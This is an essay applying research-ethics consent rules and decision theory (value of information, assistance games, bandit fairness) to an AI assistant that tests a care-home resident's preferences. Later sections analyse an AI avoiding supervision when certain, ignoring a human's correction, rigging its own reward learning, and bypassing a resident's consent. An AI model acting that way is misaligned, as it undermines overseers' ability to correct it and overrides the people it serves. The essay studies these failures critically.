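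A user may also wrongly assume that the assistant will use what it learns only for her. *Community perceptions, trust, and experiences of malaria clinical research and participation* describes villagers in Cambodia who came to trust a research clinic inside their health centre partly because they mistook its research procedures for care. The villagers could at least see that the clinic did unusual things, such as repeated follow-up visits. A user has even less evidence that she is being studied, because an assistant can serve and study her with the same action. Hey (2019), in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, warns investigators not to advertise shifting odds of treatment as an advantage to participants. Developers should likewise not describe tests that mainly serve other customers as personal service.

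Concern about the misconception can become paternalistic. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* objects to ethics boards that treat a dying patient's wish to join a trial as a confusion to correct, even when the patient knows the outcome is uncertain. Similarly, a resident is not confused if they like the idea of the assistant sometimes deliberately acting against its best guess to learn what they value, and understand that it will do so.

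### When investigators may go ahead without individual consent

The Common Rule lets a review board waive consent if a study meets five conditions. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, and it must be impractical to carry out without the waiver. If it uses identifiable information, it must also be impractical to carry out without having that information in identifiable form. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and participants should learn about the study afterwards where appropriate. *Requirements and special considerations for drug trials with children across six jurisdictions* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a similar waiver in December 2023. Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*, cite reviews in which 8.8% of pragmatic trials, which test treatments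 within ordinary care, had used waivers.

Risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people face in daily life or in routine examinations. Ethicists disagree about whether a trial that randomizes patients between two accepted treatments meets this test. *Exception from Informed Consent and Waiver of Informed Consent* gives the argument that it does if a clinician would be content with either treatment, since arbitrary factors often decide which one a patient gets anyway, as London also noted. The "daily life" standard is unreliable in a care home. If staff already wake everyone at five, an assistant could classify almost any waking as minimal risk.

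The requirement that investigators be unable to do the research without a waiver is a better safeguard, because the assistant can usually ask residents for consent. A waiver therefore suits watching better than knocking, and suits records the home already keeps better than a new sensor in the bedroom. The Common Rule treats behaviour as private when people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing it. Even when the assistant doesn't need residents' permission, it can still tell them what it is doing, as the title of *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* suggests.

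The emergency exception covers patients who may die before anyone can ask for their consent. Under eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the FDA allows this only if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, the patient's condition prevents consent, and treatment must start before investigators can get a representative's agreement. The experimental treatment must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, and there must be no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. Investigators must consult the communities concerned and publicize the plan and its risks beforehand, and an independent committee must monitor the data. If investigators can't reach a legal representative in time, they must try to ask a family member whether he or she objects. They must later tell the patient or the family about the trial and their right to leave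 it.

*Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) introduced the FDA's rule allowing some emergency research without consent, which the agency called a "narrow exception". Research into what people value will hardly ever qualify, because nobody's life depends on finding out immediately whether a resident likes breakfast. The public notice and consultation that the rule requires are still worth using when a care home wants to test something on a whole corridor of residents.

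Proxy consent matters more in a care home. Emanuel and colleagues say that a proxy should choose what the person would choose if she could or, if nobody knows that, what is in her best medical interests. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the main international statement of principles for medical research, adds that investigators must seek the agreement of a person who can still express a view, and should respect her refusal. They may include someone who can't consent only if the study is likely to benefit her or carries minimal risk and burden. Under this standard, the man in the Australian evidence would have ended the test by fighting off the staff, even if his family had consented.

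An assistant that will be learning for years can't rely on broad consent for all its experiments, because in the Common Rule broad consent covers only the storage and later research use of information and biological samples. A resident could give broad consent for a developer to study her morning records, but not for unspecified knocks in the future. People asked for broad consent are told what kinds of research may follow and that they might have refused some of the particular studies. If someone refuses, a review board can't use a waiver to override the refusal. A line in the terms of service about "improving the product" is an even weaker form of consent, and researchers have already run experiments on Facebook and Reddit users who did not know about them.

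The Common Rule also has a lighter procedure that suits a choice the resident can undo. It exempts "benign behavioral interventions", such as having adults solve puzzles with noise in the background, if they agree beforehand and the investigators protect their information. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and investigators must have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from the committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, explains that full review would add little protection because the risk is low and people have already agreed. By the same reasoning, asking the resident one plain question the evening before would be enough to try an open curtain and a covered tray.

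### What an agent should disclose, and how someone could decline

The resident should be told that the assistant will make some choices in order to learn, and which kinds. It might vary when a carer knocks, for example, but never her medication. She also needs to know how often this will happen, when it will end, what she might dislike about it, whether anyone else will benefit and how to stop it. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system that infers users' motivations by watching them, calls for explicit consent, user control over what the system collects, and openness about how its conclusions affect its actions. It also suggests letting users edit a proposed action before the system carries it out, which would let the resident help plan the tests.

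If she declines, the assistant should keep acting on its best guess and accept any corrections she offers. She should know that its guesses may stay less accurate, but the home must not make her service worse to punish or persuade her. She should also be able to accept some ways of learning about her and refuse others. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* advises investigators to ask whether each procedure needs consent, and a home could likewise seek her consent separately for questions, records and trial mornings. She may find it hard to refuse the staff because she depends on them for meals and washing, so someone who has no part in her care should ask for her consent.

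She should be able to withdraw just by pulling the blanket over her head. If she does, the assistant should stop testing until someone has asked her, later in the day, whether she wants to go on. Without this rule, it could easily record her reaction as a useful result and schedule the next test for Thursday.

### When disclosure changes the behaviour

A resident who knows that a knock is a test may get up to please the carer. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) handled a similar problem by telling participants that they would talk to a chatbot that mimicked human behaviour, without saying which conversational strategies it would use. Interviewers then revealed the strategies in stages, explained the whole design and let people withdraw their data.

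Medicine solves this more openly. Patients in a placebo trial agree beforehand not to be told which treatment they are getting. Similarly, the Common Rule's exemption for benign interventions allows deception only if people have agreed to be unaware of the study's purpose or misled about it. The resident could agree to three knocks in the next two weeks without knowing on which mornings they will come. Knowing about the knocks will still affect her behaviour somewhat, and she may lie awake listening for the carer. But that doesn't always make her behaviour worse evidence. If the assistant wants to know what she would endorse, it may be more useful to observe what she does with full knowledge.

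### Reading consent already takes knowledge of the person

Suppose a carer asks the resident whether she would mind a few trial mornings, and she answers, "Whatever's easiest for you." She may be agreeing, or she may have stopped expecting anyone to care what she wants. To tell which, the assistant would have to know how she talks when she is content and how much she hates being a nuisance, but it is exploring because it knows too little about such things.

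The same circularity affects disclosure. Heynemann and colleagues give the example of a violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a trial drug will damage the nerves in the fingertips. Many other patients would care much less about that risk, so a doctor needs to know something about a patient's values to decide which risks to stress. The problem is worse for proxies. A proxy who has to choose as the resident would needs to know her values, but the assistant would be exploring because nobody knows them. Relying on her best medical interests won't help much either, since they hardly settle whether she would enjoy company at breakfast.

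An agent can partly solve this problem because recognizing a yes or a no takes less knowledge than understanding everything a person values. A daughter may not know whether her mother would like the dining room but still know that her mother goes quiet when she is unhappy. Investigators can also work out, before meeting any participants, what a reasonable person would want to know. An agent could start with that information, learn how a particular person refuses by asking questions and drawing on what other people know, and treat an unclear answer as a refusal.

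This caution would mean that the people who are hardest to read get the fewest tests, so the assistant might go on misunderstanding them. For them, the best available arrangement is probably to get a proxy's permission and respect any sign of refusal, provided that someone with nothing to gain from the test judges what counts as a refusal. The assistant should not rely on its own prediction that the resident would agree, because that prediction would come from the same uncertain beliefs that the test is meant to correct.

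### People who never agreed

A knock that wakes the resident may also wake her room-mate. Even if the test counted as research, the Common Rule would treat the room-mate as a participant only if the investigators obtained information about her by interacting with her or changing her surroundings, or used private information that identified her. Review boards weigh the risks to participants. Institutions must have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, but these apply only after a problem has occurred.

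Requiring everyone's consent would let any neighbour veto the resident's chance to try breakfast. Consultation seems more workable. The emergency rule requires it, and Largent and colleagues examine it for trials outside emergencies. The home could tell the people on the corridor what it plans, ask what would bother them, and perhaps replace the knock with a lamp by the resident's bed. Consultation seems enough for a disturbance no worse than the room-mate would put up with on an ordinary day. If the tests would wake her for weeks, she would bear the same burden as the resident and gain nothing, so the home should also need her agreement.

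## The mathematics of when learning is worth its cost to one person

A resident can agree to a trial morning whose burdens on her will outweigh its benefits to her. Decision theorists check for this by assigning a number to how good each outcome would be for her and then calculating the value of information. The calculation is simplest when the same person bears the burdens and gets the benefits.

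### What an answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for a language-model assistant that must either question its user or get on with the task. The assistant has a credence b(θ) in each possibility θ about what the user wants, and U(θ, a) is how good action a would be if θ were true. If it acts now, it picks the action with the highest expected utility, so the value of acting on its current beliefs b is

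V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summed over θ.

If it asks a question q first, each possible answer y would turn b into new beliefs b_y, and the assistant would then choose the best action for those beliefs. It doesn't know which answer it will get, so it weights each one by its probability:

V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y), summed over y.

The value of information is V_post(b, q) − V(b). The assistant should ask only if this is larger than the value lost by bothering the user.

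In the care home, suppose the right choice on a given morning is worth 10 to the resident and the wrong one −10, and the assistant's credence that she prefers sleep is 0.7. Letting her sleep is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and waking her is worth −4, so V(b) is 4. If the assistant asks the evening before and she answers truthfully, it will make the right choice whatever she says, so V_post is 10 and the answer is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Even if the question is a nuisance that leaves her 1 worse off, asking makes her 5 better off overall.

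An answer has value only if it could change what the assistant does. If the resident's answers are right 90% of the time, following them is worth 8 a morning, and the value of information falls to 4. If they are right only 70% of the time, it falls to zero, because the assistant's own guess is already that accurate and hearing "breakfast" would only make the two options look equally good. Dong and colleagues prefer this calculation to the common rule of asking whenever confidence is below a threshold, because that rule ignores the stakes. Being 70% sure is enough to choose someone's jam, but not to guess about an allergy.

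Their assistant looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop asking too early. Suppose two carers each independently report the resident's preference correctly 65% of the time. After one report of "breakfast", the assistant would still think sleep more likely and wouldn't change its choice, so a single report has no value by itself. Two reports of "breakfast" would lower its credence in sleep to about 0.40 and change its choice. But because it values questions one at a time, it would ask neither carer.

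### Why free information never hurts an ideal reasoner

In these examples the value of information is sometimes zero but never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds generally. If an ideal reasoner can make an observation without giving anything up, she expects to do at least as well by observing before she chooses as by choosing straight away.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof, which needs little more than a table. Each row is an action, each column is a possible result of the observation, and each entry is the action's utility given that result, multiplied by the probability of the result. For a truthful answer from the resident, the entries are 7 and −3 for sleep, and −7 and 3 for waking. Someone who chooses without observing has to pick a whole row, and the better row adds up to 4. Someone who observes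 first can take the best entry in each column, for a total of 7 + 3 = 10. This total can never be less than that of the best row, because each entry in that row is also available to someone who picks column by column. The two totals are equal only if one action is best whatever the result.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Others had found much the same argument earlier. Frank Ramsey wrote a version in an unpublished note, Leonard Savage published one in 1954, and Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Graves extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of the resident's face in a dark room, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989).

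### When free information can hurt

The theorem depends on assumptions that real agents often fail to meet. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) collects the known exceptions. The theorem can fail if observing changes the facts the choice depends on, or if the reasoner can't count on using the evidence sensibly afterwards. Other people's responses can also make free information harmful. For example, once a resident tells the home that she doesn't mind missing breakfast, the kitchen may stop keeping a plate for her.

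Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* gives two stranger exceptions. Imagine a clock with one hand, no numerals and sixty possible positions, which a person can read only to within one position either way. She is offered two bets, one that the position is odd and one that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking, she thinks odd and even equally likely, so she declines both. If the hand is at 53 and she looks, she knows only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she buys the bet on even and loses. Looking would lead her to buy the losing bet at every position, and since she knows this beforehand, she should not look.

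The example conflicts with Good's assumption that people can always tell exactly what they have observed. Some philosophers defend that assumption. If they are right, the person would work out the hand's true position and the example fails. Ahmed and Salow need only the weaker point that the assumption is not obviously true. It is certainly not obvious for an assistant that reads a sleepy face and cannot tell precisely what it saw.

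The other exception involves caution. Many people would take a certain million dollars over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing, but would also take a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. This pair of choices violates expected utility theory, though some decision theorists think it reasonable. People with these preferences may have reason to refuse free information, because a partial result could lead them to pick the option they now reject. An assistant that gives extra weight to a resident's worst mornings could be in the same position.

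Bradley and Steele (2015) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that the theorem also does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as an assistant whose credence in sleep is "somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8".

Ahmed and Salow think a safer principle holds in all of their examples: a rational agent will make her action depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely, even if she doesn't learn the answer herself. This suggests an easy solution for the care home, though they don't discuss one. The resident could hang a sign on her door at night, and the carer could knock only if it reads "breakfast". The assistant's schedule would then follow her wishes even if the assistant never learned them.

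### How many mornings repay one knock

Suppose there is no sign and the resident can't answer questions. Letting her sleep is worth 4 a morning in expectation and reveals nothing, so acting on that best guess for N mornings is worth 4N. Waking her on the first morning is worth −4 in expectation, which is 8 less than letting her sleep. If her reaction shows which she prefers, every later morning is worth 10 instead of 4, and the total is −4 + 10(N − 1), or 10N − 14.

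Over two mornings, the best guess gives the higher total, 8 to 6. Over three, waking her once gives the higher total, 16 to 12, and the difference grows by 6 with each further morning. A truthful answer that took 1 off the total would do better than both, giving 29 over three mornings.

More generally, let p be the credence that she prefers sleep, with p at least 0.5. Letting her sleep is worth 10(2p − 1) and waking her is worth the negative of that, so waking her sacrifices 20(2p − 1) that morning. The gain on each later morning is 20(1 − p). Waking her once is therefore worthwhile if N is greater than p/(1 − p), which is the odds that the best guess is right.

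| Credence that she prefers sleep | Cost of one knock | Gain on each later morning | Mornings needed to come out ahead, including the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 100 |

Theoretical equipoise forbids any expected sacrifice, so it permits a knock only at p = 0.5. The value-of-information rule permits a sacrifice that the same person can expect to recover. Clinical equipoise can also permit a sacrifice, but the patient may never recover it.

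The rule is more permissive than it first appears. For a resident who will stay a year, it favours one knock even if the assistant is 99.7% sure that she would rather sleep. That may be tolerable for a knock, but the same arithmetic applies to more harmful actions. The calculation also assumes that her taste will not change for a year. If her taste typically lasts two weeks, the assistant should count only about fourteen mornings, and it should not knock once it is about 93% sure that she would rather sleep.

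### Why assistance games need no command to explore

The assistant in this example learns because learning increases the total, so it needs no separate instruction to be curious. Assistance games, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", build on the same idea. The human and the machine take turns and receive the same reward. The machine starts with probabilities for the human's possible goals, updates them after each human action, and looks for the plan with the highest expected total reward over the whole game.

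For three mornings, that plan is to knock, because 16 is more than 12. If the stay has no fixed end and each morning counts for a constant fraction of the one before, knocking is still better if that fraction is above 4/7, or about 57%. If the fraction is lower, the assistant will never knock. The goal in an assistance game already includes an incentive to explore, whereas engineers often add a separate one to other learning systems, for instance by making them act at random some of the time.

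The human also has a reason to teach. A resident who knows the assistant is watching can gain by exaggerating, for example by sitting up and reaching for her slippers when she might otherwise have dozed for another minute.

The same reasoning can lead a machine to let a human overrule it. In a simple version, the machine can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then approves the plan or switches the machine off. If she always chooses what is better for her, deferring lets her take the best entry in each column of Good's table, while acting alone limits the machine to a single row.

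Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that an uncertain machine should always defer to a person who makes no mistakes if communicating with her carries no penalty. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the machine should defer only when its own uncertainty outweighs hers, so a machine with no uncertainty should never defer to her. In 1,000 simulations, machines learned from 30 noisy preferences, and those that kept only a single best estimate never deferred. If communication does carry a penalty, a machine that is certain will avoid supervision even by someone who makes no mistakes.

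### Two results from 2026

Solving an assistance game exactly is usually too hard for a computer, so *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies how close a human and an assistant can get to the exact solution by learning as they go. It measures their regret, which is the gap between their total reward over T rounds and what the best fixed arrangement in hindsight would have earned. An arrangement specifies which signal the human gives for each preference and how the assistant responds to each signal.

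The algorithms' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that benchmark. The total shortfall from this level over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so with sixteen times as many rounds, the shortfall per round is about half as large. If the pair agree on a code beforehand, so that the human can signal a whole new policy at once, the total shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T, and the same increase in rounds cuts the shortfall per round to about a quarter.

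No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 63% unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem is hard when a person has fewer signals than wishes. The pair must then choose a limited set of responses that together suit as many of her wishes as possible, and the number of combinations grows rapidly. This matters little for a resident with a bell and a blanket, since a computer could try every arrangement.

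Two other limits on the guarantee matter more in a care home. First, the algorithm receives the reward after every round, but a resident who eats well and then snaps at everyone gives an assistant no accurate score for the morning. Second, the guarantee covers only the long-run total, so it doesn't limit how bad any one morning can be.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how a machine can ignore a person who is trying to correct it. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. One shape still needs two blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block at the side. The first shape required that move, but for the second she could just as well have started with the top block.

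A robot that treats her move as ordinary building will count it as weak evidence for the first shape. If the robot's credence in that shape was b, its new credence is at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, the new credence is still below one half, so the robot goes on to build the second shape. She has no other move that would stop it, and it doesn't help if the robot assumes that she is perfectly rational.

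The robot can solve this problem by assuming that she chose her move with its reaction in mind. Someone who wanted the second shape would have avoided an ambiguous move and put her block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. In games where the human can signal every goal without giving up any reward, this reasoning resolves the robot's uncertainty in one step. The robot is then corrigible, meaning she can redirect it whatever it believed before.

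This works well with a person who thinks about how the robot will react. Suppose instead that she doesn't, and that the robot starts with a credence of 0.2 that she wants the first shape. On the paper's scoring, where getting both moves right is worth 2, the more sophisticated robot would average 1.2 and the simpler one 1.6, because people who want the second shape would start at the side half the time, and the sophisticated robot would then misread them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that its robot still gives people more control over the outcome, which is true for people who know the code. A half-asleep resident probably isn't using a code, so an agreed signal such as a bell seems safer than inferring what she wants from how she turns over.

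### What the models leave out

All of these calculations treat the resident's permission as information or as a loss to be weighed. Suppose her answers are right 90% of the time, the assistant can ask her only once, and a knock would settle the question. For stays of up to 19 mornings, the assistant does best to ask first. From 20 mornings on, it does best to knock without asking, because the risk that her answer is wrong does more expected harm over a long stay than one bad morning. The arithmetic is correct, but an assistant that followed it would bypass someone who could have spoken for herself.

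A larger penalty for acting without permission only moves the threshold to a longer stay. Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking instructions to shut down above every other goal, so that no amount of usefulness can outweigh them. A designer could treat a resident's refusal the same way, but the priority would have to apply to refusals she has expressed. If it applied to refusals the assistant merely predicts, the slightest chance that she might object would outweigh any benefit, and the assistant could do nothing.

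Good's theorem also guarantees only an expected gain, calculated from the reasoner's own probabilities. Suppose the assistant's credence that a resident prefers sleep is 0.7, but 95% of residents like her do. The assistant expects one knock to leave her 4 better off over three mornings, but on average it leaves such residents 16 worse off. The assistant's list of possible preferences can also omit the true one. A woman who would enjoy breakfast but hates a sudden knock fits neither "prefers sleep" nor "prefers breakfast", and her scowl will make the assistant wrongly confident that she prefers sleep. Once it is certain, it no longer has a reason to ask, so it won't discover the mistake. Designers can reduce this danger by keeping the assistant's credence in "something else" above zero.

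The formulas require a single utility for each outcome, but people often have incomplete preferences, meaning that they cannot rank two options and do not find them equally good either. A resident may value both rest and company and have no settled way of trading one against the other. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone who must choose between such options repeatedly may switch between them, and a machine that assumes a complete ranking will consider her irrational. This is dangerous because machines have less reason to defer to people they consider irrational. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people pick both options and learning several utilities instead of one.

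An assistant could test whether the resident's preferences are incomplete by slightly improving one option. If she values sleep and breakfast exactly equally, adding her favourite marmalade should make her choose breakfast. If she still can't choose, observing her for more mornings won't reveal a ranking, because she doesn't have one yet.

She may be able to form one by thinking about it. London, the philosopher who bases equipoise on equal respect, and Mohseni prove a counterpart to Good's theorem, showing that under fairly broad conditions, stopping to draw finer distinctions within one's own values has positive expected value. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. The resident might likewise find that she wants breakfast for the company, which she could have at eleven. The theorem is about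 an agent's own values, though, so an assistant can prompt this kind of reflection but can't do it for her.

The last omission causes the most trouble for an agent that explores, because a test may change the preference it is meant to measure. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues found that an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it can gain by steering its learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve. For example, when noise in the corridor spoils most lie-ins, an assistant that judges itself by the resident's later wishes does better if she comes to want breakfast. Such an agent may also refuse to learn, or choose an action that is worse than an available alternative under every goal it considers possible.

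Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent cannot shift, on average, what it will end up concluding. The care home assistant can check this by comparing its current credence that the resident prefers sleep, 0.7, with the average credence it expects to have later. If it knocks once, it expects a 70% chance of finding that she prefers sleep, so the average is still 0.7. If it predicts an 80% chance that she would want breakfast after a month of daily waking, its average later credence in sleep falls to 0.2, so the month would mostly change her preference instead of revealing it. London and Mohseni similarly require that nobody should expect an option to look better, on average, after thinking it over.

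The guarantees also depend on passing the check. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves that if preferences can shift in the worst possible way in response to play, a pair with two signals for three preferences may lose at least a sixth of a point per round, out of a maximum of one, however long they practise. Ordinary habits are not as harmful as this worst case, so learning may still work, but the guarantee no longer applies.

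Armstrong and colleagues' stronger condition is that learning should only uncover facts the agent can't influence. An assistant could meet it by aiming at what the resident wanted on the day she arrived, because waking her now can't change that. But then it would have to ignore any wishes that come from the friendship she has since made at breakfast. If her later wishes are to count, someone other than the assistant should judge whether they came from her life in the home or from the assistant's tests.

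## Who pays when one person's experience teaches an agent about others

So far, the resident who put up with the knock also got the better mornings that followed. Suppose instead that forty residents come for respite care, one after another, each for a single morning. They all have the same preference between sleep and breakfast. None of them has eaten in this dining room, so asking them won't settle which they prefer, and the assistant's credence that they prefer sleep is again 0.7.

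Waking the first resident lowers the expected value of her morning by 8, by the same calculation as before. The assistant learns from her reaction what the other 39 prefer, which raises the expected value of each of their mornings from 4 to 10. The expected total for all forty residents is 386 if the assistant knocks and 160 if it doesn't. The first resident goes home at noon and gets none of the gain.

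In 1971, the French statisticians Joseph Lellouch and Daniel Schwartz named the two sides of this conflict individual ethics and collective ethics. Under individual ethics, a doctor gives each patient the treatment that currently looks best for that patient. Under collective ethics, she chooses treatments that will produce the best results for all patients, including later ones. An agent following individual ethics would let all forty residents sleep, while one following collective ethics would wake the first.

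Both have awkward results. Individual ethics protects the first resident but leaves 39 people with worse mornings than they could have had. Collective ethics sets no fixed limit on what one person may have to bear. Waking the first resident would still give the higher total if the knock left her worse off by 233 instead of 8, and the limit rises with every extra resident who would benefit.

### What could justify the knock to her

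The first resident could fairly reply that the gain in the total goes to other people. A better argument is that she would have chosen a home that wakes its first resident if she had not yet known her place in the line. With an equal chance of each place, she could expect 9.65 from that home and 4 from one that never wakes anyone.

But she does know her place in the order, and she never made that agreement. The argument is stronger if she has already benefited in the same way if, for example, the assistant makes her tea as she likes it because earlier residents put up with bad tea. Someone who uses such an assistant for years will sometimes go first and more often follow others, while someone who stays one morning may only ever go first.

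A lottery looks fairer because everyone runs the same small risk. Before anyone arrives, the assistant could draw one of the forty places and knock only on that morning. However, residents who come before the drawn place don't benefit from anyone else's experience, and the expected total falls from 386 to 269. The first resident can expect 3.8, still less than the 4 she would get if the home never woke anybody. No rule for choosing whom to wake can give her more than 4, because the assistant has no earlier resident to learn from. The home can only offer her something else in return or ask her to accept the risk for the others.

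Asking her may be enough for a single knock, if she knows that the benefit will go to other people. London allows personal interests to be sacrificed, but this only partly supports the point because he had in mind research with a more important purpose.

### Regret, and what its total hides

Computer scientists study such choices as bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options and learns what each pays only by trying it. They usually judge a method by its regret, the measure already used for assistance games. If μ* is the average payoff of the best option and r_t is the payoff in round t, the regret after T rounds is

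R_T = Tμ* − Σ E[r_t], summed over the T rounds.

An assistant that knew the residents' preference from the start would give each of them 10, for a total of 400. Averaged over the assistant's credence, letting everyone sleep has a regret of 240, and waking the first resident has a regret of 14, all of which falls on her. A method that took 0.35 from each of the forty residents would have the same regret, so a designer who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer that method.

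Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, split total regret by group, counting toward a group's regret only the rounds in which one of its members arrives. They call this a grouped bandit. Their simplest example can be adapted to a care home with two wings. Residents of either wing can eat in the dining room. Otherwise, those in the north wing get a cold tray in bed and those in the south wing get a hot one. The assistant knows how much people enjoy the trays, but it has yet to learn that the dining room is worse than both, and it must send some residents there to find out. A north-wing resident loses less by trying it, because they give up only a cold tray, so total regret is lowest if north-wing residents do all the testing.

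Baek and Farias prove that this pattern holds generally when each group has a fixed set of options. If one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any method that minimizes total regret in the long run leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone. Such a method does its testing on that group because testing there adds the least to total regret. The same reasoning favors running medical trials where ordinary care is poorest, which is close to what critics of the hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau feared.

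### Dividing the burden by bargaining

Baek and Farias divide the burden with a bargaining rule that John Nash proposed in 1950. The rule starts from the regret each group would have if it learned alone. Suppose the dining room is worth 0 on average, the cold tray 0.5 and the hot tray 0.7, and individual meals vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. In the long run, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of mornings. Learning alone, the north wing would have a regret of 4 times that logarithm, and the south wing about 2.9 times. The north wing's regret is higher because its tray is closer in value to the dining room, so telling them apart takes about twice as many visits.

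Each group's gain is its regret when it learns alone minus its regret when the groups share what they learn. If only north-wing residents test the dining room, the south wing gains 2.9 and the north wing gains nothing.

Nash's rule then picks the division that maximizes the product of the gains or, equivalently, the sum of their logarithms. A division that leaves one group with no gain has a product of zero, so the rule never picks it if another division gives every group a gain. In this example, the product is largest when south-wing residents make about a quarter of the visits. The north wing then gains about 1.0 and the south wing about 1.4, while total regret rises from 4 to 4.4. When Baek and Farias simulated 3,000 rounds with these values, total regret was 4.7% higher than under the method that minimizes it.

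The rule uses a product because Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions. Under it, no group could gain more without another gaining less, and groups in identical positions get identical gains. The division also stays the same if one group's gains are measured in different units, or if an option the rule would not have picked is removed. The condition about units is useful here because nobody knows how to compare one person's bad morning with another's. Other theorists have replaced the last condition and reached different divisions, so the rule is not the only defensible one.

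Baek and Farias also tried their method on records of 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. The method had to learn whether to give a low, medium or high dose based on a patient's characteristics. They compared three racial groups, which they label only A, B and C, and then two age groups.

| Group | Regret if it learned alone | Regret when the total is lowest | Regret under Nash's rule | Change in the group's gain |
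|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 | +8.0% |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 | −28.6% |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 | +223.7% |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 | +17.6% |
| 70 or over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 | −11.3% |

Under the method with the lowest total regret, group C gained 7.6 from sharing, while group B gained 69.2. Nash's rule raised C's gain to 24.6 and reduced the three groups' combined gain by less than 1%. For the age groups, it reduced the combined gain by about 6%.

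These are long-run calculations from old records. Baek and Farias fitted a model to the data and treated it as the truth, and no patient received a dose this way. Fairness can also reduce the combined gain by more than it did here. In randomly generated problems with three groups, Nash's rule typically reduced it by 7%, but in problems with a more lopsided structure it reduced it by a third, and with fifty groups by about half.

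Group B's regret more than quadruples under Nash's rule, and its members might well object, though they still do much better than they would have done alone. But the first of the forty residents would have slept and tested nothing on her own, so sharing can't improve her morning and no division gives everyone a gain. Nash's rule suits groups whose members keep arriving, but even then it doesn't protect the particular member who gets the test.

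### Free riders and neighbours

The other 39 residents are free riders in the economist's sense, though none of them chose to be. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018) calculated the size of this advantage in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*. When a good method learns alone, its regret keeps growing, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Someone who can watch such a learner can keep her own total regret below a fixed limit, however long she continues. Often she doesn't need to see the results of the learner's choices, because copying its most frequent choice is enough.

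Copying fails when people want different things. In a second model, Jung and colleagues let each person give her own weight to features such as noise and decor. A free rider can still do well if her weights are a suitable combination of other people's, but she needs to know both their weights and how much they enjoyed each choice. If she lacks either, her regret may grow as it would for a lone learner. An assistant therefore has to know a good deal about earlier residents to spare later ones, and the earlier residents may lose some privacy in addition to any sleep they lose while it learns.

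*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. It also shows that one group can harm another just by using the same system. In its example, an algorithm sends each driver over one of two bridges. Of these drivers, 95% can use only the top bridge, most of the rest can use only the bottom one, and a few can use either.

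The algorithm favours options it knows less about. When everyone uses the system, it learns a lot about the top bridge and sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. If the minority used the system alone, the algorithm would know the bottom bridge better and send those drivers over the top one. The majority's presence therefore slows those drivers down if the top bridge is faster and helps them if the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably achieve the better of the two results.

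Baek and Farias call this example somewhat pathological, because the difference between the bridges shrinks as the planned number of journeys grows. They argue that if the difference stays fixed and the system runs long enough, the majority can only help. This long-run result is less reassuring for a resident who stays a week than for the city as a whole.

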